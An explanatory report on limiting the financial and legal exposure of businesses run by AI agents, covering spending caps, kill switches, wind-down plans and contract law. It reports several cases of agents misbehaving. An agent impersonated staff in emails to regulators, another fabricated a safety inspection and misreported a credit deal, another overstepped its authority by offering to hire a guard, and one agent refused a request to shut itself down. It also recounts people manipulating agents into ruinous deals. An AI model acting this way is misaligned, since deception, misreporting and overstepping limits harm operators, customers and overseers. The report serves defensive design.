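# Spending caps, kill switches and wind-down procedures for businesses run by AI agents

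## What an autonomous business is and what its operator has to limit

In an autonomous business, an AI agent, which is a program built around a language model, makes the everyday decisions about buying, pricing, contracts and staff. The operator is the person or company that sets up the agent, funds the business and is legally responsible for it. The agent can place orders and make promises at any hour without asking, and the operator pays for the results. To limit these costs, the operator can cap the agent's spending, keep a way to stop it, and plan in advance how to close the business. Such businesses are still few and mostly experimental, but some have traded for months with real money, leases and human employees.

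One of them is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, signed a three-year lease on the premises. It then put an agent named Luna in charge, with internet access, a corporate card and a budget of $100,000. Luna's task was to set up a shop there and run it profitably, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. Luna also has authority over opening hours and supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit.

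Accounts differ on how much Luna does unprompted. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's second week, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consignment deals for art, that no human approved beforehand. When a checkout tool broke, Luna referred the matter to "the Board", apparently its name for the people at Andon Labs. The Next Web judged that every important decision had followed a human prompt. The post is Luna's own account and comes without logs, so it is weak evidence that Luna generally acts independently. The two accounts are compatible if Luna handles routine purchases alone and people step in on larger matters, but routine purchases are enough to concern an operator worried about money.

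### Three other businesses

Andon Labs began with a smaller experiment, run jointly with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 the two companies put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's first report, *Project Vend*, describes a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and further sites in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but people still had to deliver the goods and rescue the agent from bad deals with customers.

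The Andon Café in Stockholm also belongs to Andon Labs, which signed the lease and put an agent named Mona in charge. Business Today (2026) gives the start date as 18 April 2026. AP reported that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and an Andon Labs employee who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical equipment.

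The café's finances have been poor. In June, a screen on its wall showed 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000, a fall of 93.8% in under three months (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). That figure overstates the running losses, since much of the money went on one-time setup costs. But setup costs do not explain the café's position in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the language model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

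Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, instead bought businesses that already had customers. In November 2026 it launched Steve-001, a network of agents that runs three small online businesses under Skyfall's ownership. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investment firm NextView described a plan in which the AI would handle pricing, growth and operations, while people would sign the legal paperwork, set up the initial systems and file the taxes. By Skyfall's own account, one business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. These results don't show whether any of the businesses covers its costs.

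### How a business agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot pay a supplier. To make an agent of it, developers place the model inside an ordinary program that offers it tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email, changing a price, booking a shift or charging a card. The program then runs in repeated cycles:

1. The program gives the model its instructions, any new messages and some stored notes.
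2. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in the details, for instance a supplier, a product and a quantity.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next cycle.

A customer's call, an incoming invoice or a timed reminder can start the cycle again, so the business keeps running overnight and at weekends. An agent's tools determine what it can do. Claudius began with web search, a notebook, a messaging channel, control of the shop's prices and an email tool that reached only Andon Labs. Luna has far more tools. Andon Market lists a bank account, procurement, email, a phone system, hiring and staff scheduling.

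Memory is a weak point in this design because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and months of trading do not fit into it. The program therefore stores notes outside the model, and the model has to look them up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that once earlier orders have dropped out of the window, Mona "completely forgets" having placed them. Petersson thought this was the likely cause of the café's ordering problems, which included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny room. An operator cannot expect such an agent to keep its own running total of spending. A budget that exists only in the agent's instructions is a weak control, so something outside the model has to track the spending.

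Larger businesses divide the work among several agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes Andon Labs' shops, where a lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. A sub-agent is another run of a language model with its own instructions and tools. Dividing the work also causes new faults. During a routine website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, a growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, which sent it straight back, and the two kept passing it between them. One of them lacked the access needed to make the change. Steve now includes a coordinating agent that resolves such cases.

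Project Vend tested whether one agent could control another's spending. In the second phase, Claudius reported to a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this weakness to the two agents sharing the same underlying model and therefore the same blind spots. Limiting Claudius's tools was a firmer control. It had no payment interface, so it had to go to a human before every purchase, however persuasive the preceding conversation had been.

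### Who holds the legal roles

In law, only persons can own property, owe debts or make contracts, and the term covers both human beings and organisations such as companies. The United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden do not count software as a person. An agent therefore cannot own stock, owe rent, employ anyone or be a defendant in court, so a human or an organisation has to take on each of those roles.

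Andon Labs is the operator of Andon Market. It signed the lease, so it is the tenant. It also formally employs the two people Luna hired to run the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. A company owes the card issuer for charges on its corporate card, and Luna's access to the bank account doesn't make it the owner of the money there. The profits and losses also belong to the company.

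The businesses' own wording can suggest that the AI is the owner. Andon Market's home page presented the shop as "AI-owned" and carried a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Claudius was told in its instructions that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Such wording may attract visitors or influence a model's behaviour, but it doesn't shift liability. Skyfall AI markets Steve as the world's first AI chief executive, but the same press release leaves business-critical decisions with a human owner.

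An order that a company's software places will generally bind the company, much as an order from an automatic restocking system would. The same reasoning applies to more than purchases. When an Anthropic employee reported thefts from the office fridge, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating pay at $10 an hour. Another member of staff pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire and that the rate was below California's minimum wage. Had someone started work on those terms, any wage claim would have been against the companies behind the shop. Emrah Karakaya of Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology raised a harder case with AP, asking who is to blame if a customer of the café gets food poisoning. The answer depends on the facts and on national law, but someone other than Mona would have to pay.

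### Cap, kill switch and wind-down

Operators have three main instruments, and the record so far suggests that none can stand in for the others. A spending cap limits the money the agent can pay out, whether per payment, per period or in total, which restricts what can go wrong while the agent is running. A kill switch lets an authorised person or system stop the agent from acting, whatever it is doing. A wind-down is the planned ending of the business's activities while it can still pay what it owes. It deals with what those activities leave behind, such as the lease, the staff, the stock and customers waiting for orders.

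A spending cap is not enough on its own. Within two weeks of taking over the Stockholm café, Mona had impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so no spending cap would have blocked them. To keep Mona from sending more, someone would have had to stop the agent or remove its access to email. A cap on payments also doesn't prevent an agent from making promises, which can cost more than the cap.

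A kill switch without a wind-down plan can also leave staff without the authority to keep a business running. In June 2026 two visitors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline because of an outage. The employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorized staff to do so. The purchase then took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken. Stopping Luna deliberately would leave the shop in much the same position, with staff on the payroll, rent falling due and no one able to complete a sale. A stopped business needs a caretaker, a person named in advance to run what remains of it.

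The switch must also work without the agent's consent. A request that the agent can decline is not enough, even when it comes from someone with the authority to shut the agent down. Lichtenberg reported that before a conference in June 2026, a member of *Fortune*'s staff asked Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs, to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and Vendo refused. The refusal was arguably correct, since the staff were trying to trick the agent and it had no reason to accept such an order from them.

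A wind-down plan achieves little if the agent keeps trading. Anthropic recorded that Claudius once agreed its discount codes made no sense and announced that it would abolish them, but was offering them again within days. An agent instructed to sell off its stock and order nothing new could similarly start ordering again and spend the money meant for final wages and refunds. The plan works only if the operator can cut off new orders and has put that money where the agent cannot reach it.

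### The example shop

Published figures for the real businesses are patchy, and none fully shows what the operator has promised to pay. An invented business, the example shop, makes the sums easier to follow. Its funding, lease length and staff size match those of Andon Market, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Starting figure |
|---|---|
| Money from the operator | $100,000 |
| Lease | 36 months at $8,000 a month |
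| Employees | 2 |
| Stock, at cost | $20,000 |
| Owed to customers | $4,000 |

The agent can draw only on the $100,000, but the operator could lose more than that because rent over the full term of the lease comes to $288,000.

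## Financial exposure: what an agent can cost beyond what it spends

The bank balance doesn't show most of what an autonomous business could cost its operator. A fuller measure is exposure, which is the most the operator could lose because of what the agent has done so far, whether or not money has left the account. Exposure has four layers.

| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | Payments that have left the account | Stock, fees, wages already paid |
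| Commitments | Promises the business must still keep | Remaining rent, an open order, store credit |
| Contingent debts | Sums the business will owe only if something happens | A promise to pay the difference if a price rises |
| Harm to third parties | Compensation for injury or loss to others | A customer's food poisoning |

A card limit caps only what an agent spends by card. The agent can still order goods on 30 days' credit, issue a voucher or guarantee a price by email. The card limit may block payment when the bill arrives, but the business still owes the money.

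### Store credit at two cents on the dollar

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines that AI agents ran in the offices of AI and related companies. One agent launched a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1. A customer who didn't want anything in stock asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer then asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. The customer told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed to give $50,000 of credit.

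The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit itself. No cash came in, and Andon Labs counted the remaining $49,000 of credit as a direct loss. The agent still reported the sale to Andon Labs as a $1,000 cash injection. No money left the shop's account during the deal, so a limit on payments could not have blocked it.

The real cost could have been lower or higher than $49,000, because store credit costs a shop whatever it pays for the goods the customer takes. If goods cost the shop 60% of their shelf price, honouring $49,000 of credit would cost $29,400. But credit has no fixed cost when the agent that issues it can also cut prices. This agent set the prices, and during Happy Hour it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It calculated that the goods cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue, though it is a poor source for that total because it had just misjudged a $50,000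 sale.

The agent eventually asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the Happy Hour orders. Its customers were office workers, many of whom tried to trick the machines for fun, and they had little reason to sue. A member of the public with the same credit might have insisted on using it.

At Andon Labs, a human had to complete each purchase. This control worked when someone copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, because nobody placed the order. But the human check came after the agent had agreed to the price, so it limited what the shop paid suppliers without limiting what the agent promised customers.

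### The onion contract

In the second phase of Project Vend, a product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, drew up the terms, which Anthropic published. They set a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would then pay the engineer the difference if the market price was above $0.65, or collect the difference if it was below.

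The shop would never have handled any onions. It would have lost 400 × (January price − $0.65), so each extra cent on the January price would have added $4 to the loss.

| January price per pound | Result for the shop |
|---|---|
| $0.00 | Gains $260 |
| $0.50 | Gains $60 |
| $0.65 | No payment |
| $0.80 | Loses $60 |
| $1.30 | Loses $260 |
| $2.00 | Loses $540 |
| $5.00 | Loses $1,740 |

The shop could gain at most $260, because a price cannot fall below zero, but its potential loss had no limit. Little money was at stake within the range of wholesale prices that Seymour Cash had found, $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. Larger deals were the greater danger, since a price of $0.80 would have cost the shop $6,000 on 40,000 pounds. Seymour Cash also suggested using the same model for other bulk goods. A matching fixed-price order from a wholesaler would have offset the risk, but the terms didn't include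 one.

Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the deal would break the Onion Futures Act of 1958. That objection was about legality, not the possible loss. It may also have been wrong, since the Act's wording covers contracts made on a board of trade (an organised exchange) or under its rules. The Act doesn't cover potatoes, so nobody could have raised the same objection to a potato deal.

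### Harm to third parties

Some claims against a business come from people who never contracted with it. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). These were a laboratory's test agents rather than agents running a business, and the claims are still allegations. But the case illustrates why this kind of liability has no natural limit, since compensation depends on the victim's losses, however small the agents' budget was.

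A shop's agent can cause harm in more ordinary ways. When an Andon Labs employee asked one of the vending agents for its latest monthly safety inspection, the agent made up a report that described the wiring as compliant and the fire suppression as working. If a landlord had relied on that report before a fire, the resulting claim could have been many times the value of the business. Claudius proposed to message the fridge thieves and demand payment, although it could not identify them. A customer it wrongly accused might have had a claim for defamation. Liability insurance can pay part of such claims, up to the policy's limit, if the policy covers what the software does.

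### How an agent's promises bind its operator

An agent's promise costs the operator money only if the law treats it as the operator's own. In the United States, the starting point is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. The drafters reasoned that the intention needed to form a contract comes from the people who program and use the machine.

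An operator therefore cannot escape an order just by proving that nobody at the company saw it. Section 14 removes only that objection, and whether the parties reached an agreement, and on what terms, still depends on ordinary contract law.

The agent's authority also matters. Under agency law, which deals with people who act for others, a person has actual authority to do whatever the principal has authorised, and apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the person may act. *Delegating to Machines* applies both ideas to AI. A merchant may reasonably trust an order that comes through a user's authenticated account, but courts have yet to settle how far that trust can extend. In a shop, a company email address, a corporate card and a history of paid orders would all support a supplier's belief that the agent may place orders.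 A line in the agent's instructions forbidding orders above $500 would not weaken that belief unless the supplier knew of it.

Strictly, software cannot be an agent in this legal sense. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes how the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, addresses this with an example. A dog's owner has trained it to fetch beer from a shopkeeper, who then bills the owner. If the dog starts making trips that the owner never authorised, the owner still has to pay, because the dog is an instrument through which the owner buys beer. A chatbot can be an instrument in the same way.

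The UK has no direct equivalent of section 14. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the English law firm Cripps, starts from the ordinary rule that a seller's terms bind a buyer only if the seller brought them sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract was made. That rule is harder to apply when only software has read the terms.

### Rulings and proposals since 2024

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had advised that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page on the same website ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice, which Rivers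 took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The case is often cited for more than it decided. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by careless statements. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and its decision doesn't bind courts in the United States or the UK. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis.

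In August 2026, a US appeals court considered AI agents in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI shopping assistant. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's view that a customer who sends the assistant to Amazon's site is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). The dispute concerned computer-access laws, so it did not settle who is bound by an AI agent's contracts, but attributing the tool's acts to its user is consistent with the Restatement's treatment of the dog.

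A January 2026 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court in China looks more favourable to operators. A user named Liang found that a chatbot had invented a university campus, and the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong. The court rejected Liang's claim, and neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that an AI cannot independently make a binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company. The second ground would offer little protection to a shop operator, who deploys an agent specifically to make offers and place orders.

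Law reformers mostly favour holding the user of the system responsible. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact, was published by the United Nations body for international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, goes further and argues that existing contract law can handle such cases without a special regime.

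### When the other side should have known

An operator does not have to honour every absurd promise its agent makes. In American contract law, a party who made a serious mistake can often undo the contract if the other side had reason to know of it. English law has a narrower rule that covers only mistakes about the terms themselves. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act leaves an agent's errors to general contract law. It gives a special right to withdraw only to individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 and gets no chance to correct it.

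Under optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, the other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. Ben probably could not rely on the $50,000 of credit, because he talked the agent up from $1,000. The older law of mistake fits the case less well, because the agent restated the terms accurately and praised them. A court would have to consider what the operator had intended, rather than only what the software did.

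The onion contract would have been much harder to undo. Its price was in the middle of the market range, so the engineer had no reason to suspect an error, however much onion prices later rose. The same goes for the 6,000 napkins that Mona ordered in Stockholm, if the supplier did not know how small the café was. The defence helps when terms are absurd, but an agent can also lose a lot of money on terms that look normal.

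A business with a good defence may still have to argue it in court. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) describes a North Carolina tenant, Laura Mack, who owed $4,000 in rent. The landlord's AI agreed by email that she could pay on November 30, but the landlord evicted her, claiming not to have known about the promise. Mack has gone to court. Her emails were signed in the apartment complex's name, and the landlord had told residents that the AI could handle questions about rent. Both facts support apparent authority, and a tenant would not recognise a short extension as a mistake.

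Operators can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing limits with regular suppliers in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses for this, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. In one version, any action outside the parameters in the contract counts as an "unexpected outcome", and the parties can agree who bears the loss. A shop and its wholesaler could set a maximum order size this way, and the wholesaler could no longer claim that it didn't know the limit.

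### Limited liability as an outer bound

If a limited company owns the business, creditors can normally claim only against that company's assets, and the shareholders lose no more than they put in. American corporations and limited liability companies give similar protection. A person who trades without a company is personally liable for all of the business's debts. Limited liability does not reduce what a company owes, so landlords, suppliers, staff and customers bear whatever it cannot pay.

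The protection depends on which company signed the contract. An operator that signs the leases for several shops in its own name puts all its assets at risk on each lease. Setting up a separate company for each shop keeps one shop's debts from reaching the others, unless the parent has guaranteed those debts.

Limited liability does not protect founders from debts they have personally guaranteed. A landlord may ask the founder of a new company with no trading record to guarantee the rent, and a founder who agrees owes whatever the company fails to pay. Limited liability also does not excuse people's own negligence. A founder who knew that the agent was inventing safety inspections, and left it running, could be personally liable to someone who was hurt as a result.

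In rare cases a court will disregard the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The tests vary between American states, but courts commonly look for owners who mixed the company's money with their own or gave it far too little capital, often together with fraud or injustice. English courts do this less readily, generally only when the owner used the company to evade an existing legal duty. An agent with access to several accounts could mix funds without anyone noticing, so keeping accounts separate helps protect the owners from liability as well as keeping the books tidy.

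### An exposure ledger for the example shop

Suppose the agent in the example shop has spent $40,000, half on stock and half on fittings and setup, and the first month's rent is not yet due. An exposure ledger lists each layer at its full amount.

| Layer | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | Stock and setup | $40,000 |
| Commitments | Rent, 36 months at $8,000 | $288,000 |
| Commitments | Owed to customers | $4,000 |
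| Commitments | Wages and notice pay for two employees | Add from their contracts |
| Contingent debts | None so far | $0 |
| Harm to third parties | No known claims | No reliable figure |
| **Known total** | | **$332,000** |

The agent has used 40% of its budget, but the known exposure is more than three times the full budget. The lease belongs in the ledger even if a human signed it, because the shop's revenue has to cover it.

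The $288,000 is a maximum that a right to end the lease early, a subtenant, a negotiated exit or a new tenant could reduce. If the shop could leave after 12 months without a penalty, the rent would fall to $96,000 and the total to $140,000. If a new tenant took over the full rent after six months, the figures would be $48,000 and $92,000. The operator should enter a lower figure only when the lease guarantees it, since a subtenant may never appear. A closing sale of the $20,000 of stock may also recover some money, but possibly much less than the stock cost, so any recovery belongs in a separate note.

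The operator has to add an entry to the ledger whenever the agent makes a promise. If this agent repeated the vending machine's credit deal, the total would rise by $49,000 to $381,000, but the card statement would not change. A promise like the onion contract has no maximum amount to record, so the operator would have to forbid such promises or require a limit in each one.

Limited liability would change who bears these losses. Suppose a separate company, funded with the $100,000, runs the shop and closes at this point. Leaving aside wages and any money from the stock, the company has $60,000 in cash and owes $292,000 to the landlord and customers. If it pays the customers in full, the landlord is left $232,000 short, and the operator has lost $100,000. If the operator had personally guaranteed the lease, the operator would also owe the $232,000, for a total loss of $332,000.

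## Spending caps: the kinds of limit and where they are enforced

Spending caps limit only the money an agent pays out, so they would not have stopped the $50,000 of store credit or the onion contract. Payments are easier to control because a program can check each one against a limit before it goes through. Most operators need several caps, since an agent can lose $10,000 on one mistaken order or on a thousand small ones.

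### Six kinds of cap

The limits in this table are assumptions for the example shop.

| Cap | Rule in the example shop | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | No payment above $1,000 | One oversized order, such as 1,000 units instead of 100 |
| Rolling period | No more than $3,000 in any seven days | Many small payments in quick succession |
| Lifetime total | No more than $60,000 in all | A slow drain that stays under the weekly limit |
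| Approved payees or categories | Only named wholesalers and service providers | Payments to fraudulent or irrelevant sellers |
| Approval threshold | A person approves anything above $500 | Unusual purchases that need judgement |
| Computing budget | $600 a month for language-model fees | Agents that run up fees without buying anything |

With only the $1,000 limit per payment, the agent could spend the shop's whole $100,000 in 100 payments. The weekly limit slows this down, but an agent that spent $3,000 every week would still spend it all in about 33 weeks. The lifetime total would stop it after 20 weeks. But a lifetime total doesn't count income, so a profitable shop that keeps buying stock will also reach it, and the operator will have to raise it. A loss limit, which caps cumulative losses, avoids this problem.

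The caps will block some legitimate bills, such as the shop's $8,000 monthly rent, which exceeds the $1,000 limit. The operator can pay the landlord directly or add a rule that lets the agent pay the landlord $8,000 once a month.

The effect of a period limit also depends on when the period starts. The payments company Stripe issues cards for AI agents, and under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* every date-based period begins at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in San Francisco. An agent with a $500 daily limit could spend $500 just before midnight UTC and another $500 just after. A true rolling limit counts spending over the 24 hours before each payment, so it would block the second $500.

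A list of approved payees limits who the agent can pay, but not what it buys. The Stockholm café's 6,000 napkins, for example, could have come from a wholesaler that any sensible list would include.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. The protocol runs eight checks on each payment, including most of the caps above and some useful additions. One addition refuses any payment that would take the balance below a set minimum, which could protect money the operator has set aside for closing the business. Another sends the first payment under a new policy to a person for review.

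Approval thresholds depend on the approver reading each request. Wang warns that someone who receives many requests in a short time, such as 50 in half an hour, may start to approve them without reading them, and AESP has no defence against this. A $20 threshold could protect the example shop less well than a $500 one because it would trigger more requests.

### Three places to enforce a cap

An operator can write a cap into the agent's instructions, build it into the software that carries out the agent's actions, or set it with the card issuer, bank or wallet that holds the money.

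| Place | What compares the payment with the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The language model | A mistake or a false message can defeat it |
| Software around the agent | Ordinary code under the operator's control | It fails if the agent has another way to pay |
| Card issuer, bank or wallet | The payment provider's code | The provider knows little about the purpose of the payment |

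A spending cap written into an agent's instructions is only text that the model reads, alongside supplier emails and customer messages. It fails if the model omits an earlier order from the total, adds wrongly, or acts on a false message that the owner has raised the limit. More exact wording doesn't solve this. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable rules that accompany an agent and mark actions as allowed, denied or in need of escalation. Even these rules set a firm limit only if a separate program enforces them.

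An experiment on a different kind of rule suggests that instructions can fail when users resist them. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested an airline's customer-service agent that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. Simulated customers at first refused to say yes and told the agent to stop asking. When the rule was only in the instructions, an agent built on GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks, and one built on Claude Haiku 5.5 broke it in 29 of 128 runs. The Haiku agent never broke it with cooperative customers.

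Sikaroudi then tested Concordat, a software library that withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer had said yes. Neither model made an unconfirmed change, and the library made no significant difference to how many tasks they completed. The lack of violations was partly guaranteed, because the same check for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The failures of the instructions-only agents are stronger evidence. They concern consent instead of money, and neither model is among today's strongest, but a spending rule in the instructions also depends on the model obeying it.

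Ordinary code in the operator's software around the agent can compare each payment with the limit. If the limit is $1,000 and the payment is $1,200, the code refuses it regardless of the model's reasoning. Trading firms check orders in a similar way before they reach an exchange. The operator's software can also use the most information, including stock levels, past receipts and other agents' spending.

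This layer works only if every payment passes through it. An agent that has the card number, or the cryptographic key that signs payments, can bypass it. Wang acknowledges that AESP's guarantee fails in that case. AESP reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself rather than from the agent's description, which may be wrong if the agent has been deceived.

A limit enforced by the card issuer or bank still applies when the agent has the card number or when the operator's own software has a bug. But the issuer sees little more than the amount, the merchant and the type of business, so it cannot tell whether the operator needs what the agent is buying. It also sees only its own accounts. An agent with two cards from different issuers, each limited to $500 a day, can spend $1,000 a day.

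Neither of these outer layers helps if the agent can change the limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains that some accounts can let an agent create cardholders and cards. A new card has a default limit of $500 a day, so an agent with this access could create ten cards and spend $5,000 a day. A limit on the cardholder covers all of that person's cards, but the agent could also create more cardholders. The operator should not let the agent issue cards or raise limits. In AESP, a budget increase requires the owner's fingerprint or face scan.

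### Card controls

Stripe lets an operator give each agent its own virtual card, with limits per purchase and per period and a list of the types of business the card can pay. The operator can also issue single-use cards.

When the agent tries to pay, the merchant requests an authorisation, which is approval for a stated amount. Stripe first applies the card's limits. It can then send the operator's server the amount, the merchant's name and any notes the operator attached to the card, such as an order number or the only supplier the card is meant for. The server has two seconds to approve or decline. If it doesn't respond in time, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so those rules need to be strict enough to work alone. Nobody can review a purchase in two seconds, so any human approval has to come before the agent reaches the checkout.

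Card limits can also lag behind spending. Stripe adds up a card's spending on a best-effort basis and warns of delays of up to 30 seconds. An agent that makes several purchases within that time could exceed a daily limit.

### Payment protocols for agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets an agent prove what its owner has authorised. For a purchase the agent will make alone, the owner signs an "open mandate" containing the limits. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase, and the payment provider checks the closed mandate against the open one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to do the checking and treats the agent as a potential attacker.

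The limits in AP2's Payment Mandate cover the size of a payment, the permitted payees, the dates, the total budget and the number of repeat payments. A provider can check the size of a payment from that payment alone. To check a $1,000 budget, someone has to keep a running total of every earlier payment under the mandate. Farigate, a small vendor of software for checking agents' payments, records AP2 budgets and repeat limits but does not yet enforce them across payments. An operator should therefore ask which company keeps the total before relying on a signed budget.

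AP2 is also at an early stage. In July 2026 the website-analysis company Lumar found early pilots but no verified production use by outside companies.

x402 is a protocol for paying online services one request at a time. A server answers a request with a price, and the agent's software signs a payment and sends the request again. Two of x402's *Payment Schemes* handle single payments: "exact" charges a fixed price, while "upto" lets the buyer authorise a maximum and the seller charge for actual use. A third groups many small payments together. The blockchain network Base gives an "upto" example in which the buyer authorises $0.10 and pays $0.04.

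That maximum applies to one request. A thousand such requests could still cost $100, so the buyer's own software has to limit the total. Base advises developers to check each payment before signing it, set caps per request and per session, and track total spending across every running copy of the agent. The wallet's rules should also not depend on any instructions the seller sends back.

### Budgets for computing costs

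Caps on purchases leave out the cost of running the agent, which can be much larger. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave agents small budgets to buy data for financial research, but the budgets didn't cover language-model fees. Those fees made up 58.4% to 99.9% of the total cost across 12 models. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data and $2.20 on model fees, so even a strict cap on purchases would have controlled almost none of its spending.

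Cloud companies offer budgets for such costs, but many of these budgets don't stop spending. The alerts-only type described in Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* tracks costs and sends emails. If an agent gets stuck in a loop on a Friday night, the bill keeps growing until somebody reads the email and acts on it. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* shows how a developer can connect an alert to a script that turns off billing.

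The newer type of budget described in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget and pauses the service at 100%. Cost reports arrive late, so the pause is not immediate and the customer pays for any excess. Google Cloud therefore suggests setting the budget slightly below the real limit. According to IT Brief UK, the feature is in public preview and covers one service in one project for a fixed month. Costs elsewhere, such as fees paid directly to a model's developer, need their own caps.

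If the paused service runs the agent's model, the business loses its manager, much as Andon Market did during its outage. The pause also ends automatically when the next budget period starts. An agent that got stuck in a loop and used up its budget could resume on the first of the month before anyone has found the cause, unless the operator has turned it off separately.

### Reserving money before a purchase

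Suppose the example shop has $500 left in its budget and two sub-agents each try to spend $400. Both check the balance at the same moment, see $500 and go ahead. Together they spend $800, which is $300 over budget, although each followed the rule.

The remedy is to reserve money before spending it:

1. The agent asks to spend up to a stated maximum.
2. The software checks the maximum against the available money and, as part of the same step, reserves it.
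3. The agent places the order.
4. When the final charge arrives, the software records the actual amount and releases the rest of the reservation.
5. If the order falls through, the software releases the reservation once the payment can no longer go ahead.

The available money is the budget minus settled payments and minus open reservations.

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
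| Start | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| First sub-agent reserves $400 | $0 | $400 | $100 |
| Second sub-agent asks for $400 and the software refuses | $0 | $400 | $100 |
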